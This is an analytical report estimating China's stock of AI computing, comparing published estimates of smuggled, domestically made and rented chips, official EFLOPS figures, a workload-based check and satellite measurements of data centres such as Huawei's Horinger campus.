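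Values near the middle of those ranges, about 75 sellers and 1,600 chips each, give 120,000 chips. The lowest values give 8,000 and the highest give 1.8 million, though the simulation rarely draws two extremes together. CNAS's published median for 2024 was 140,000 chips, with a 90% interval of 17,500 to 780,000. Most of that spread comes from sales per seller, which has a far wider range than the number of sellers. The simulation only works out what the analysts' ranges imply and adds no evidence about smuggling. Assuming that the typical seller moved 3,000 chips would roughly double the estimate.

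Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) adds a second line of evidence by estimating the flow of smuggled chips both as they leave the legal supply chain and as they are sold in China.

Allegations of chip smuggling in indictments and news investigations from 2024 and 2025 add up to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents, but two cases account for about nine-tenths of that. In the first, US prosecutors have accused several employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion of Nvidia hardware, which Epoch AI converts to about 141,000 H100-equivalents. Prosecutors explicitly trace only $510 million of servers to China, though other passages in the indictment suggest that at least half of the hardware got there. The other case is Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company. It imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia found about 86,000 when it inventoried the company's sites.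 Epoch AI's model allows for the possibility that none of the missing chips reached China.

The analysts then reduced the alleged totals to allow for error and divided by the share of smuggling that becomes public. Their central guess for that share is about 25%, based on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud, and the result depends heavily on it. If 130,000 H100-equivalents from the known cases arrived, a 25% detection rate implies 520,000 in total, a 10% rate implies 1.3 million and an 80% rate only about 160,000. Epoch AI's median for this end of the smuggling chain is 530,000.

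A version of CNAS's calculation, based on sales in China, gave a median of 700,000. Epoch AI averaged random draws from the two models to get its headline figure of 660,000 H100-equivalents through 2025, with a 90% interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Averaging narrows the interval, which is justified only if the two models' errors are unrelated. They are partly related, since some of the chips that reporters saw on sale in China may be the same ones that prosecutors say left Supermicro, so the interval is probably somewhat too narrow.

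CNAS counted physical chips in a single year, so its estimate of 140,000 is not directly comparable with Epoch AI's 660,000. Epoch AI reran the earlier models to put all the estimates in the same units.

| Estimate | Chips, median | H100-equivalents, median | 90% interval, H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS, 2024 | 136,000 | 103,000 | 13,000–599,000 |
| Epoch AI, 2024 | 169,000 | 159,000 | 64,000–419,000 |
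| ChinaTalk, 2025 | 216,000 | 312,000 | 176,000–565,000 |
| Epoch AI, 2025 | 280,000 | 480,000 | 189,000–1,289,000 |

Epoch AI and CNAS assumed different mixes of models, so their median estimates of chips smuggled in 2024 differ less in number of chips than in H100-equivalents. Epoch AI thinks smugglers carried more of the newest models, such as Nvidia's B200, which counts as about 2.5 H100s. CNAS assumed that about a third of the chips were old A100s, each worth less than a third of an H100. ChinaTalk counted CNAS's 140,000 chips as 140,000 H100-equivalents, which is too high if CNAS was right about the mix.

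### One indictment and a gap in the customs records

ChinaTalk's simulation for 2025 first gave a median of 240,000 H100-equivalents. After the criminal charges in the Supermicro case became public, ChinaTalk's analyst raised the lower bound on smuggling to account for them, and the median rose 30% to 312,000.

That jump is a reason for caution about the method. A simulation of this kind is supposed to allow for undiscovered smuggling, so finding some should not change the median much unless the case is bigger than the analyst thought likely. ChinaTalk's original ranges evidently gave too little weight to a single scheme worth billions of dollars. Discovering another scheme of similar size would raise the estimate again.

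Trade statistics can provide evidence of smuggling that doesn't depend on police work. China recorded $3.8 billion in server trade with Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion. Juniewicz argues in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* that this $3.2 billion gap fits a pattern of smuggling.

The direction of the gap makes sense because a smuggler has to deceive officials where the chips leave, but not where they arrive. Selling export-controlled chips is not illegal in China, so the importer can declare them truthfully. In October 2026, for example, officers at Kuala Lumpur's airport found 30 AI servers that the shipper had declared as electronic components, according to The Straits Times' *AI chips worth $15.5 million seized at Malaysia airport, customs authority says*. A false description like that would keep the servers out of Malaysia's export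 figures but not China's import figures.

The gap could also have innocent causes. China generally records imports by the country where the goods were made, so a server built in Malaysia and sold through Singapore could appear in China's records as an import from Malaysia and in Malaysia's records as an export to Singapore. Import values also include freight and insurance, though these cannot explain a sixfold difference. The figures also don't show how many of the servers held AI chips. If all of the $3.2 billion was spent on smuggled AI servers at the Supermicro price, it would have bought about 180,000 H100-equivalents, more than a quarter of Epoch AI's median estimate.

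Researchers who trace individual shipments have documented far less than that. C4ADS (2026), an American nonprofit that investigates illicit trade, found 56 chips worth $1.7 million in Chinese institutions' purchases over about six months, and $13.4 million of Nvidia chips that travelled through Vietnam, India and Malaysia between 2022 and 2025. It says its findings almost certainly understate the total. The Malaysian seizures linked to the airport syndicate were worth a little over 100 million ringgit (about $25 million). At the Supermicro price, Epoch AI's median estimate would be worth about $12 billion. Either nearly all smuggling is missing from the public record or the simulations' estimates are too high. The two big cases support the first explanation, as one alleged scheme was worth a hundred times as much as the syndicate's seized shipments.

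### Huawei's output

In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, head of the US Commerce Department's export-control office, the Bureau of Industry and Security, told Congress that Huawei could make at most 200,000 Ascend chips that year. Three months later *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025), a report by the research firm SemiAnalysis, estimated 805,000. Kessler published no calculation, so outsiders can only work out which assumptions might explain the gap.

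Counts of China's AI chips depend partly on what "chip" means. A factory prints many copies of a processor on a silicon wafer, and each copy is called a die. Another plant then packages the dies with stacks of high-bandwidth memory. A million dies could become a million Ascend 910Bs or, since each 910C holds two, half a million 910Cs. Patel and colleagues counted 805,000 finished packages, including 653,000 910Cs, which would need about 1.46 million dies in total.

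Another possible explanation for the gap is Huawei's stockpile. According to Patel and colleagues, Huawei violated US export controls to obtain more than 2.9 million Ascend dies from TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer, enough for 1.45 million 910Cs. An estimate that covered only dies from Chinese factories would miss all of them. The stockpile wouldn't explain the whole gap, since Patel and colleagues thought SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, could also print dies for about a million 910Cs in 2025.

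That last claim depends on yield, the share of dies that work. Larger dies are more likely to contain a defect. Each 910C die covers 665 square millimetres, so about 37% would work at 0.15 defects per square centimetre, a value chosen here for illustration. A wafer has room for about 80 of these dies, so 5,000 wafers a month would produce 1.8 million working dies a year, enough for nearly 900,000 910Cs at two dies each. At a yield of 20%, the same number of wafers would be enough for 480,000. SMIC publishes neither its yield nor the number of wafers it sets aside for Huawei. Huawei's newer Ascend 950 uses dies of about 400 square millimetres, of which 55% would work at the same defect density.

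Memory is the tightest limit. A 910C needs eight stacks of high-bandwidth memory. Patel and colleagues estimated that China had procured 13 million foreign stacks, enough for 1.6 million 910Cs. Samsung shipped 7 million of them in the month between the US announcing its ban in December 2024 and enforcing it. Patel and colleagues expected this stock to run out and China's own memory maker, CXMT, to produce only 2 million stacks in 2026, enough for 250,000 to 300,000 910Cs. They therefore predicted that Huawei would make fewer chips in 2026 than in 2025 if nobody smuggled in more memory.

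Epoch AI's September 2026 study of Huawei instead estimates a rise from 800,000 chips in 2025 to 1.5 million in 2026. The memory forecast was about right, though. Epoch AI thinks that only about 240,000 of the 1.5 million will use Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory, while 430,000 will use the remaining foreign stockpile and memory smuggled in 2025, and 80,000 will use newly smuggled memory. The other 750,000 are 950PRs, a version of the 950 that Huawei apparently designed around slower, more plentiful memory. Patel and colleagues had dismissed such memory as unsuitable for leading models.

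Epoch AI's estimate of 800,000 chips for 2025 and SemiAnalysis's estimate of 805,000 are not fully independent, so their close agreement is limited support for either. Epoch AI relies partly on other analysts' estimates, and its forecasts of Chinese memory output start from SemiAnalysis's figures. ChinaTalk took its Huawei numbers from Epoch AI. A Wall Street Journal report that Huawei expected to ship 1.5 million chips in 2026 is better corroboration because it appears to come from a different source.

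Even the high estimates put Huawei far behind Nvidia. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's 1.5 million chips in 2026 are equivalent to 880,000 H100s, compared with 23 million for Nvidia's 5.9 million chips. Huawei's total is less than 4% of Nvidia's, or about 6% if Huawei is at the top of Epoch AI's interval and Nvidia at the bottom. Nvidia makes about four times as many chips, and they are nearly seven times as fast on average. If Huawei had to rely on Chinese high-bandwidth memory alone, its output could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. In an implausible case where Huawei smuggles in ten times as much memory in 2028 as Chinese factories supply to it, Epoch AI estimates that its output would still be only about 11% of Nvidia's.

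Huawei accounts for about 700,000 of the 904,000 H100-equivalents in ChinaTalk's domestic total. Nine smaller designers, including Alibaba's T-Head, Baidu's Kunlunxin and Cambricon, had sold nearly 1.2 million chips, almost as many as Huawei, but these add only about 200,000 H100-equivalents. Several of the counts stop in mid-2025, so they were already out of date when ChinaTalk used them.

### Chips rented abroad

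Chinese companies had good reasons to rent chips on a large scale. Data centres in countries such as Malaysia could buy Nvidia's newest chips, each equivalent to several H100s, and renting them looked legal. A customer could also openly ask for tens of thousands at once, more than a smuggler could easily supply.

Outsiders have trouble counting the chips that Chinese companies use in data centres abroad because Nvidia's sales figures include the chips but don't show who uses them. A data centre in Johor may serve a Chinese company, an American one or both, and the mix can change from month to month. ChinaTalk asked the four big American cloud providers what share of their computing served Chinese firms, and none would give a figure.

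Its analyst therefore ran another simulation. It starts from clusters that Chinese companies are known to use, above all one that Oracle runs for ByteDance in Johor, and from projects by Tencent and Alibaba elsewhere in South-East Asia. It adds ranges for data centres in America, Europe and the rest of Asia, based partly on tender documents. It then multiplies the result to allow for undiscovered clusters. The multiplier is a guess, and the 1,026,000 figure depends directly on it. ChinaTalk calls renting the most uncertain part of its estimate, but its interval for smuggling is proportionally wider, so the rental interval is probably too narrow.

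ChinaTalk also wrote in April that communication delays probably prevented Chinese companies from using rented chips for large training runs. That argument was weak, because during training the chips mostly exchange data with each other, and the engineers in China only need to send instructions and collect the results. By November ChinaTalk considered rented chips central to frontier training. Its *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* cites an analysis by Will DePue, formerly of OpenAI, that found signs of Nvidia's Blackwell chips in six leading models from four Chinese laboratories. Those laboratories could only have rented the chips or bought them from smugglers.

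The same article estimates that about a fifth of China's computing was rented in November 2026, down from more than a third in April. ChinaTalk built a new model between the two estimates, so the drop doesn't show that Chinese companies rented less. Of the computing good enough to train the most advanced models, the article estimates that a third was rented, or about 1.2 million H100-equivalents. If the 1.2 million counts only the rented chips, as it seems to, and these are no more than a fifth of all China's computing, the total would be at least 6 million, over twice the April estimate.

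### The new rental rules

In November 2026, the US government and Nvidia both acted to limit Chinese firms' renting of AI chips. Early in the month, Nvidia told data centre operators that at least 51% of their business had to come from non-Chinese companies, according to Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese firms’ remote access*. The US Bureau of Industry and Security's new rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), took effect on 19 November.

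Anyone who supplies advanced chips to a foreign data centre now needs a licence if they know that the data centre will give companies with Chinese headquarters or parents a significant amount of computing. The limit is 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the limit is about 760 H100s. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a guide to the rule by the law firm Morrison Foerster, explains that data centres that share work over a network count as one site, so an operator can't avoid the limit by splitting a Chinese customer's chips between connected buildings.

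Data centres that already serve Chinese companies above the limit have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence. The rule also requires a licence to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, but exempts companies with American parents if the exporter reports the shipments. ChinaTalk notes that the rule doesn't yet cover a Chinese company that rents chips inside the United States. Another exemption covers the systems that shops and social media companies use to recommend products and videos. Outsiders will struggle to check that a company like ByteDance uses the exempted chips only for recommendations.

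The rule could make the public estimates worse. Chinese companies rented chips openly because an October 2023 rule had restricted chip exports "for an entity" based in China without explicitly mentioning rentals. *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (The National Law Review, 2026) reports that the bureau now says the 2023 rule always covered rentals. Morrison Foerster calls the bureau's claims about past deployments contestable. Either way, data centres now have a reason not to disclose their Chinese customers, and those customers have a reason to use intermediaries. The bureau will receive licence applications and monthly shipment reports, but outside analysts are unlikely to see them. It is unclear whether the bureau will use this information, and ChinaTalk doubts that the Commerce Department will enforce the rule.

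### Three shares of the world's computing

Published estimates of China's share of the world's AI computing include about 5%, about 10% and about an eighth. The components of ChinaTalk's estimate show where most of the difference comes from. This report compares them with Epoch AI's figure of 20 million H100-equivalents worldwide, which ChinaTalk also used.

| What counts as China's | H100-equivalents | Share of 20 million |
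|---|---|---|
| Legal purchases and Huawei chips | 1.16 million | 6% |
| Plus other Chinese designers' chips | 1.37 million | 7% |
| Plus smuggled chips | 1.82 million | 9% |
| Plus chips rented abroad | 2.84 million | 14% |

The lowest published estimate of China's share is just over 5% at the end of 2025, from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). It counts the Nvidia, AMD and Huawei chips that mainland companies bought. It leaves out smuggled chips. It also leaves out rented chips, because Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* assigns each chip to its owner, not its user. For example, a chip in Johor that ByteDance rents from Oracle counts as Oracle's. The underlying totals come from Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, which covers Huawei but none of the smaller Chinese designers.

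The 10% comes from a newer database that Epoch AI introduced in October 2026. It uses customs records to estimate where chips have ended up since 2022, and adds chips that China made. The method works because factories in Taiwan package almost all advanced AI chips, so most cross a border where customs records are kept, as Yam News explains. The records can include a smuggled chip if somebody declares it on arrival, but a rented chip counts toward the country where it is located. The result is close to the 9% in the table. China's share of the number of chips is higher, at 18%, because many of its chips are slow.

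ChinaTalk's figure of an eighth includes rented chips. The share is closer to a seventh, since 2.84 million is 14% of 20 million. Without the rented chips, ChinaTalk's figure would be about the same as the one from customs records.

China's share also depends on the date of the estimate. Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* found that the world's stock of AI computing has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. If China had added no chips after April 2026, its share would have halved by November.

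### What H100-equivalents hide

The H20 is the best example of the unit's limits. It counts as 0.15 of an H100 because Nvidia made its arithmetic slow enough to stay below the 2023 thresholds, but its memory is faster, at 4 terabytes per second against the H100's 3.35.

Whether a chip's arithmetic speed or memory speed matters more depends on the work. A model writes an answer one token at a time, and for each token the chip has to read the active parameters and the record of the conversation from memory. The arithmetic for one token takes little time, so the chip spends most of its time reading from memory. When the chip processes a long prompt or trains on a batch of text, it handles many tokens for each pass through the parameters, and arithmetic speed becomes the limit. An H20 is therefore much worse than an H100 for training but arguably better for serving users, as ChinaTalk points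 out.

The 1.5 million H20s in China are equivalent to 224,000 H100s in peak arithmetic speed and 1.8 million in memory speed. The smaller number is a poor guide to how many users China's chips can serve.

The comparison between Huawei and Nvidia also depends on the measure. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia's output is nearly 200 times Huawei's in computing power but 71 times Huawei's in memory bandwidth, if Huawei's output includes only the chips it could make in 2026 with Chinese high-bandwidth memory.

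Both measures compare chip specifications and leave out software and the links between chips. Huawei's software is much less mature than Nvidia's, so its chips probably achieve a smaller share of their peak speed. According to Epoch AI, DeepSeek tried to train a model called R2 on Huawei's Ascend chips but went back to Nvidia's, even though Huawei had sent engineers to help. But Huawei's CloudMatrix links more than five times as many chips at high speed as Nvidia's 72-chip system, which partly makes up for each chip's weakness.

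The unit also doesn't show who holds the chips. One seller told the New York Times that companies ordered 200 or 300 smuggled chips at a time, and Nvidia would not service a large cluster built from such chips. Ten companies with 200 H100s each add 2,000 to China's total, but none of them could pre-train a model the size of V3, for which DeepSeek used ten times as many chips as each company has.

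## Checking the chip count against usage and official figures

Analysts can check a chip count against the work the chips do. The day after ChinaTalk published its count, its analyst Nick Corvino estimated how much computing China's AI services and laboratories need and converted that into a number of chips. He also got about 2.8 million H100-equivalents. The Chinese government's total for AI computing provides a second, better check.

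### From workloads to chips

Corvino began with inference, which means running finished models for users. ChinaTalk estimates that this takes 237,000 H100-equivalents working around the clock. Demand drops at night and operators keep spare capacity for busy hours, so Corvino assumed that 55% of the chips set up for inference are busy at any moment. Dividing 237,000 by 55% gives 431,000, and training adds 128,000. Corvino treats the total, roughly 558,000, as the fewest chips that could do the work. To allow for chips that are in transit, in reserve or otherwise out of use, Corvino then assumed a whole-fleet utilization of 20%, which raises the estimate to 2.8 million.

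The largest item in the inference figure is business customers, at 50,000. That estimate starts from OpenAI's disclosure that about 200 organisations each used more than a trillion tokens a year and about 9,000 used more than 10 billion. Those minimums add up to 290 trillion tokens, which would keep 41,000 H100s busy all year at an assumed 0.8 million tokens per H100-hour. Corvino added rough guesses for other American suppliers and put China at 40% of the result, with a range of 20,000 to 70,000. The inference figure also includes 30,000 for video and product recommendations, and 45,000 for surveillance, military and industrial uses, the number Corvino trusts least.

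The two divisions magnify any error in these inputs. Each chip running inference adds nine chips to the final total, so the range for business customers alone changes that total by about 450,000 chips.

The assumed speed is a bigger problem. Corvino estimates that 300 million casual users, at 1,000 tokens a day each, would need about 1,000 H100-equivalents. That is 12.5 million tokens per chip-hour, sixteen times the speed assumed for businesses. Simple questions can go to smaller models, which may explain some of the difference. Real speeds also vary widely. In February 2025 DeepSeek published a day of data from its own service, in which about 1,800 H800s handled 776 billion tokens, or 18 million per chip-hour. More than half of the input was text that the servers had already processed and stored, which takes little computation to reuse.

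Official token counts therefore can't settle how many chips China needs. Liu Liehong, head of China's National Data Administration, put daily use at 140 trillion tokens in March 2026, according to the Fujian provincial government (2026). At 0.8 million tokens per chip-hour, processing that many tokens would take 7.3 million H100s, far more than China is thought to have. At DeepSeek's speed, it would take about 330,000, not far from Corvino's 237,000.

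### How Corvino estimated training

A training cluster may run at full capacity for weeks or months and then sit idle, so Corvino added up chip-hours over a year instead of counting chips in use. Corvino started with the chip-hours DeepSeek reported for V3 and raised them by half, to 4.2 million, to allow for under-reporting.

Corvino then extended the estimate to the whole industry. Five large companies (ByteDance, Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei and Tencent) were each assigned several big runs a year, plus an allowance for tests and failures. Corvino assigned less to ten medium-sized laboratories and five state or military-linked organisations, and added further amounts for video, image and self-driving models. The total was 298 million H100-hours a year, apparently including about 50 million for general research. That total equals about 70 V3 runs at the raised figure. If clusters train for four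 months a year and are busy for 80% of that time, each chip supplies 2,336 hours, so 298 million hours need 128,000 chips.

Removing the addition for under-reporting would cut the training pool by at most a third and the final total by about 210,000. The number and size of the runs matter more, and V3 is an old basis for comparison. Kimi K3's pre-training probably used about seven times as much computing as V3's. If the whole K3 programme used 1.1×10²⁶ FLOP, it would have taken about 93 million H100-hours at the speed V3's chips reached. That is nearly a third of what Corvino allowed for all of China, so the training figure is probably too low for 2026.

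### Two kinds of utilization

The 55% is the share of inference chips in service that are processing requests at a given moment. Corvino defines the 20% as the share of all chips China has ever bought that are doing anything at a given moment. Neither figure is a share of peak speed.

By that definition, Corvino divided the wrong number by 20%, because the 558,000 already includes chips that are idle at night or between training runs. About 271,000 chips are working, 237,000 on inference and an average of about 34,000 on training (298 million chip-hours spread over a year). Dividing 271,000 by 20% gives 1.4 million, half the published total.

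The published total makes sense if the 20% means the share of chips in service, busy or not. But then only about 10% of the whole fleet is working at any moment, which is the bottom of the 10–30% range that Corvino considers plausible.

Even if the method is right, the result depends heavily on the last divisor:

| Assumed whole-fleet utilization | Total, H100-equivalents | Effect of one more percentage point |
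|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5.6 million | −507,000 |
| 15% | 3.7 million | −233,000 |
| 20% | 2.8 million | −133,000 |
| 25% | 2.2 million | −86,000 |
| 30% | 1.9 million | −60,000 |

Corvino wrote that a shift of one percentage point moves the total by roughly 186,000. From the central value of 20%, a one-point increase actually changes the total by 133,000, and a one-point decrease changes it by 147,000. The 186,000 appears to be an average over the whole range, since the totals at 10% and 30% differ by 3.72 million, or 186,000 for each of the 20 points between them.

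### Whether the agreement means anything

Corvino and Aqib Zakaria, who counted the chips, say they did not compare numbers until both had finished, which rules out either of them adjusting an estimate to match the other's. The match is still unsurprising, because the demand-side method would have agreed with almost any supply count of the right general size.

Zakaria's 90% interval runs from 1.8 to 4.8 million chips. Corvino's estimate falls inside it if whole-fleet utilization is anywhere between about 12% and 31%, which covers more than nine-tenths of Corvino's plausible range of 10% to 30%. If every value in that range were equally likely, the estimate would have about a one in five chance of landing within 10% of 2.8 million, however many chips China really has. Corvino took the 20% utilization figure from conversations and commonly cited figures. Some of those figures may themselves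 come from comparing usage with a chip count, which would make the check partly circular.

The two estimates also conflict in their details. Zakaria's total includes about a million H100-equivalents that Chinese companies rent abroad, nearly twice the number of chips Corvino estimates are in service in China and abroad combined. Even if every chip in China were idle, nearly half of the rented chips would be unused. Companies do reserve capacity in advance, but they are unlikely to pay for that much they don't use. Either Corvino underestimates workloads or Zakaria overestimates rentals, and the errors could cancel out in the totals. The agreement between the totals is therefore very weak evidence that 2.8 million is right.

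### The government's total

In January 2026 Zhang Yunming, a vice-minister of industry and information technology, told a press conference that China's "intelligent computing power" had reached 1,590 EFLOPS in 2025 (China Daily, 2026). One EFLOPS is 10¹⁸ operations per second. Converting the total into H100s also requires knowing the number format, because chips work much faster on shorter numbers. *报告指出:我国智能算力规模位居全球第二* (高, 2026) reports that the National Data Administration gave the same total in its annual report in June and labelled it FP16, meaning 16-bit numbers.

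An H100 peaks at 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so 1,590 EFLOPS equals about 1.6 million H100s. If the figure had been an 8-bit total, it would equal only 0.8 million, because the H100 is twice as fast in that format. A 32-bit total would equal about 24 million, more than Epoch AI's estimate for the entire world.

ChinaTalk compares chips by their 8-bit speed, but its results are comparable with figures based on 16-bit speed because most AI chips, like the H100, run twice as fast at 8-bit as at 16-bit. The official total presumably covers only computing inside China, so it should be compared with ChinaTalk's count without rented chips, which is 1.82 million, or about 13% higher. This agreement is better evidence than the one between ChinaTalk's two estimates, since nobody could freely choose the divisor. But the ministry has not explained how it collects the figures, whether they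 include smuggled chips, or how it treats hardware that is installed but not working.

Later figures put the total at 2.6 million H100-equivalents by September 2026:

| End of | Official AI computing, EFLOPS | H100-equivalents, if 16-bit |
|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | 788 | 0.8 million |
| September 2025 | 1,054 | 1.1 million |
| December 2025 | 1,590 | 1.6 million |
| March 2026 | 1,882 | 1.9 million |
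| June 2026 | 2,185 | 2.2 million |
| September 2026 | 2,592 | 2.6 million |

The first figure comes from Tao's *China's AI compute centers* (2025), and the March 2026 figure comes from CGTN (2026), the state broadcaster's international arm. Both are labelled 16-bit. The June 2026 figure comes from Xinhua's *China's intelligent computing capacity reaches 2,185 EFLOPS* (2026). 周 and 赵 (2026), in *我国智能算力规模达2592EFLOPS*, report the latest total and its 146% growth in a year, which implies the September 2025 figure.

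The jump of about 540,000 H100-equivalents in three months at the end of 2025 is suspiciously large. It exceeds Epoch AI's estimate of what smugglers brought in during the whole year and equals 60% of all the Chinese-made chips in ChinaTalk's count. The ministry may have started counting facilities it had previously missed. The rise of a million over the next nine months is easier to believe, but it is still more than the 880,000 Epoch AI expects from Huawei in all of 2026.

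The market researcher IDC and the server maker Inspur expect China's intelligent computing power to reach 2,576.5 EFLOPS in 2026, up 87.9% from 2025, according to Global Times' *China’s intelligent computing power projected to soar 87.9% in 2026*. This implies about 1,370 EFLOPS for 2025, 14% below the ministry's figure.

### How the units produced "dark compute"

The ministry's older statistics put all of China's computing at 280 EFLOPS at the end of 2024, including 90 of AI computing, according to the Chinese Academy of Engineering (2025). Comparing that 90 with the 1,590 of a year later would overstate the growth in AI computing, at almost eighteenfold, because the National Data Administration's *数字中国发展报告（2024年）* (2025) labels the 280 as 32-bit. IDC and Inspur put AI computing in 2024 at 725 EFLOPS, as 谷 reported, eight times the ministry's figure. The number format can explain a gap of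 that size, since Nvidia's A100 is sixteen times as fast in 16-bit as in 32-bit arithmetic, and its older V100 is eight times as fast.

A 2023 government plan, translated by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, aimed for more than 300 EFLOPS of computing capacity by 2025, with 35% for AI. Measured in the newer unit, China's capacity appears to have reached about fifteen times that target.

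The most dramatic confusion came in April 2026, when The Star's *China’s dark compute power could be 6,000 times higher than current estimates* (2026), a South China Morning Post story, compared the ministry's 1,882 EFLOPS with China's computing power in the Top500. The ministry's figure was more than 6,000 times China's total in the Top500, which ranks the world's fastest supercomputers, and the story reported that some experts saw a possible "dark pool" of computing.

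According to the story, the two figures are not directly comparable, and the reasons account for most of the ratio. The Top500 ranks machines by their measured speed on a 64-bit calculation, while the ministry's total is a 16-bit figure and presumably adds up peak speeds. An H100 is 29 times as fast in 16-bit arithmetic as in 64-bit, so if all the chips were H100s, the official total would shrink to about 65 EFLOPS in 64-bit terms. The story's adjustment divides the total by 8 to 16, giving 120–230 EFLOPS, which is closer to a conversion into 32-bit.

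The remaining gap of about 200-fold exists mainly because the Top500 lists only machines whose owners submit results. Chinese institutions stopped submitting their best ones, and few commercial AI data centres in any country appear on the list. An American company with 100,000 H100s has 99 EFLOPS of 16-bit peak speed, 55 times the Top500 score of El Capitan, the US government machine that led the list at the time.

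Two months later, LineShine, a supercomputer in Shenzhen, took first place with 2.198 exaflops (Fortune, 2026). With that one entry added, the same calculation gives a ratio of less than 900, even though China's stock of AI chips had grown. LineShine is also not especially good at AI work. According to Jon Peddie Research, its score on a test that allows lower-precision numbers is only 3.6 times its score on the standard test, compared with more than nine times for the leading American machines.

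### Data that would narrow the range

Measured utilization would help most with the demand-side estimate. In June 2026 Xinhua reported the ministry's "overall utilization rate" for computing facilities as 71.4%, but did not define it. If 71.4% of China's AI chips were in service in Corvino's sense, the 558,000 would imply a fleet of only about 780,000, half the government's count for the end of 2025. The rate may refer to something else, such as the share of rack space that holds machines, or cover ordinary data centres as well. *人工智能算力基础设施赋能研究报告(2025年)* (2025), from the state research academy CAICT, found that the load on AI computing centres varies widely and singled out those built by local governments or state-backed companies. A national average would hide that difference.

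Officials in Beijing may already have better data. *我国建成高质量数据集超10万个,规模超890PB* (高, 2025) reports that a national platform could monitor 857,000 PFLOPS of computing by December 2025. By the end of March 2026 the platform had connected 1.37 million PFLOPS, about 72% of the official total. If it records how busy the chips are, its data could replace Corvino's guess for most of the fleet inside China. If the share in service were known to be between 18% and 22%, the demand-side range would narrow from 1.9–5.6 million to 2.5–3.1 million, assuming the workload estimates were right. Checking those estimates would take token counts broken down by model and by how much of the text the servers had already stored.

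Cloud providers hold the useful records on rented chips. ChinaTalk recommends that the US government require providers to identify their customers, as the Biden administration proposed in January 2024. A list of Chinese customers and the chips each one rents would replace the guesswork in Zakaria's rental figure.

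## Measuring data centres from satellite images and local records

Satellite images provide evidence about China's computing that doesn't come from sellers, smugglers or ministries. A data centre turns nearly all of its electricity into heat, and its cooling equipment usually stands on the roof or beside the building. Analysts count this equipment to estimate how much power a site's servers can use, and then how many chips that power could run.

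### From cooling equipment to chips

Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes how analysts compile its public directory of AI data centres. They learn of a site from news reports, company announcements or other databases and buy high-resolution images of it. Cooling units, a row of backup generators and an electrical substation distinguish a data centre from a warehouse. In China the substation is often inside a plain rectangular building, with only the cables visible.

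The analysts then identify the type of cooling, count the units and measure the fans. A statistical model, fitted to the specifications of hundreds of cooling products, converts these measurements into the heat each unit can remove:

IT power = heat removed per unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

IT power is the electricity that the servers and network equipment use. The formula includes an overhead because the cooling system also removes heat from lights and power supplies.

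At a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, the analysts saw seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across, and the model gave a cooling capacity of 210 MW. The water flow through the towers, as listed in a permit, implies a capacity of about 212 MW.

Few sites allow such a clean check. Judging by product specifications alone, the true capacity could be half or double the model's figure. Errors in practice have been smaller, and Epoch AI expects 80% of its IT power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. But the analysts tuned the model on the same data they used to measure its errors, so it may do worse on unfamiliar equipment. Misidentifying the equipment also causes large errors. At a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, the analysts mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and got 1.5 GW, far too much for a building of that size.

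The next step converts power into chips:

Chips = IT power ÷ (power per chip × overhead)

This overhead covers the rest of the server and the network, and Epoch AI sets it at about 1.74 for most chips not made by Nvidia. If the owner hasn't said which chips it installed, the analysts assume it used the ones it was buying a few months before the building opened, which they infer from estimates of chip sales. Unlike the power estimate, the computing estimate therefore depends on the national chip counts.

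Outsiders would find it hard to repeat Epoch AI's work exactly. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* points out that Epoch AI publishes its method but doesn't explain in detail how to read the images. SemiAnalysis sells a similar model to companies.

### Huawei's Horinger campus

One of the best-documented Chinese sites is Huawei's campus in the Horinger New Area, a development zone in Hohhot, Inner Mongolia. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* gives this timeline:

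| Date | State of the campus | IT power | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | Land clearing begins | 0 | 0 |
| June 2025 | One AI building running | 42 MW | 19,000 |
| May 2026 | Two running | 87 MW | 41,000 |
| August 2026 | Three running | 170 MW | 81,000 |
| December 2026 (forecast) | Four running | 216 MW | 104,000 |
| February 2028 (forecast) | Five running | 351 MW | 141,000 |

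*What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) describes a campus with three zones of nearly identical three-storey buildings. In the northern zone, one roof had three cooling towers and a few small chillers, and the roof next to it had no visible cooling. That is too little for modern AI servers, which use more than ten times as much power in the same space as the industry average, so the analysts left that zone out. The other two zones have four finished buildings, with enough cooling for 286 MW of IT power.

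A finished building may still be empty, so the analysts also looked for signs of activity. In June 2025 some fans on the first building had coloured ghosts around them, a sign that they were turning. A satellite camera records each colour at a slightly different moment, so a moving blade appears in a different place in each colour. In March 2026 water vapour hung above the same building's cooling towers. A second building was nearly complete from the outside by February 2025, but thirteen months later a crane still stood over it and there was no vapour. In May 2026 the second building's fans were turning and cars were parked in front.

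The fourth building had shown no sign of activity by August 2026. According to a local government notice, its "completion acceptance filing" was made around 23 September. Epoch AI took this to mean that construction was over and allowed three months to install the servers, which gives the forecast of December.

A turning fan shows that part of a building is running, but not how much. Epoch AI therefore multiplies the power capacity by 76%, the reported share of server racks that are occupied. This gives 81,000 H100-equivalents for Huawei's three running buildings. But the 76% is an average for the whole Horinger New Area, and the buildings would hold about 107,000 if all their racks were full or about 53,000 if only half were.

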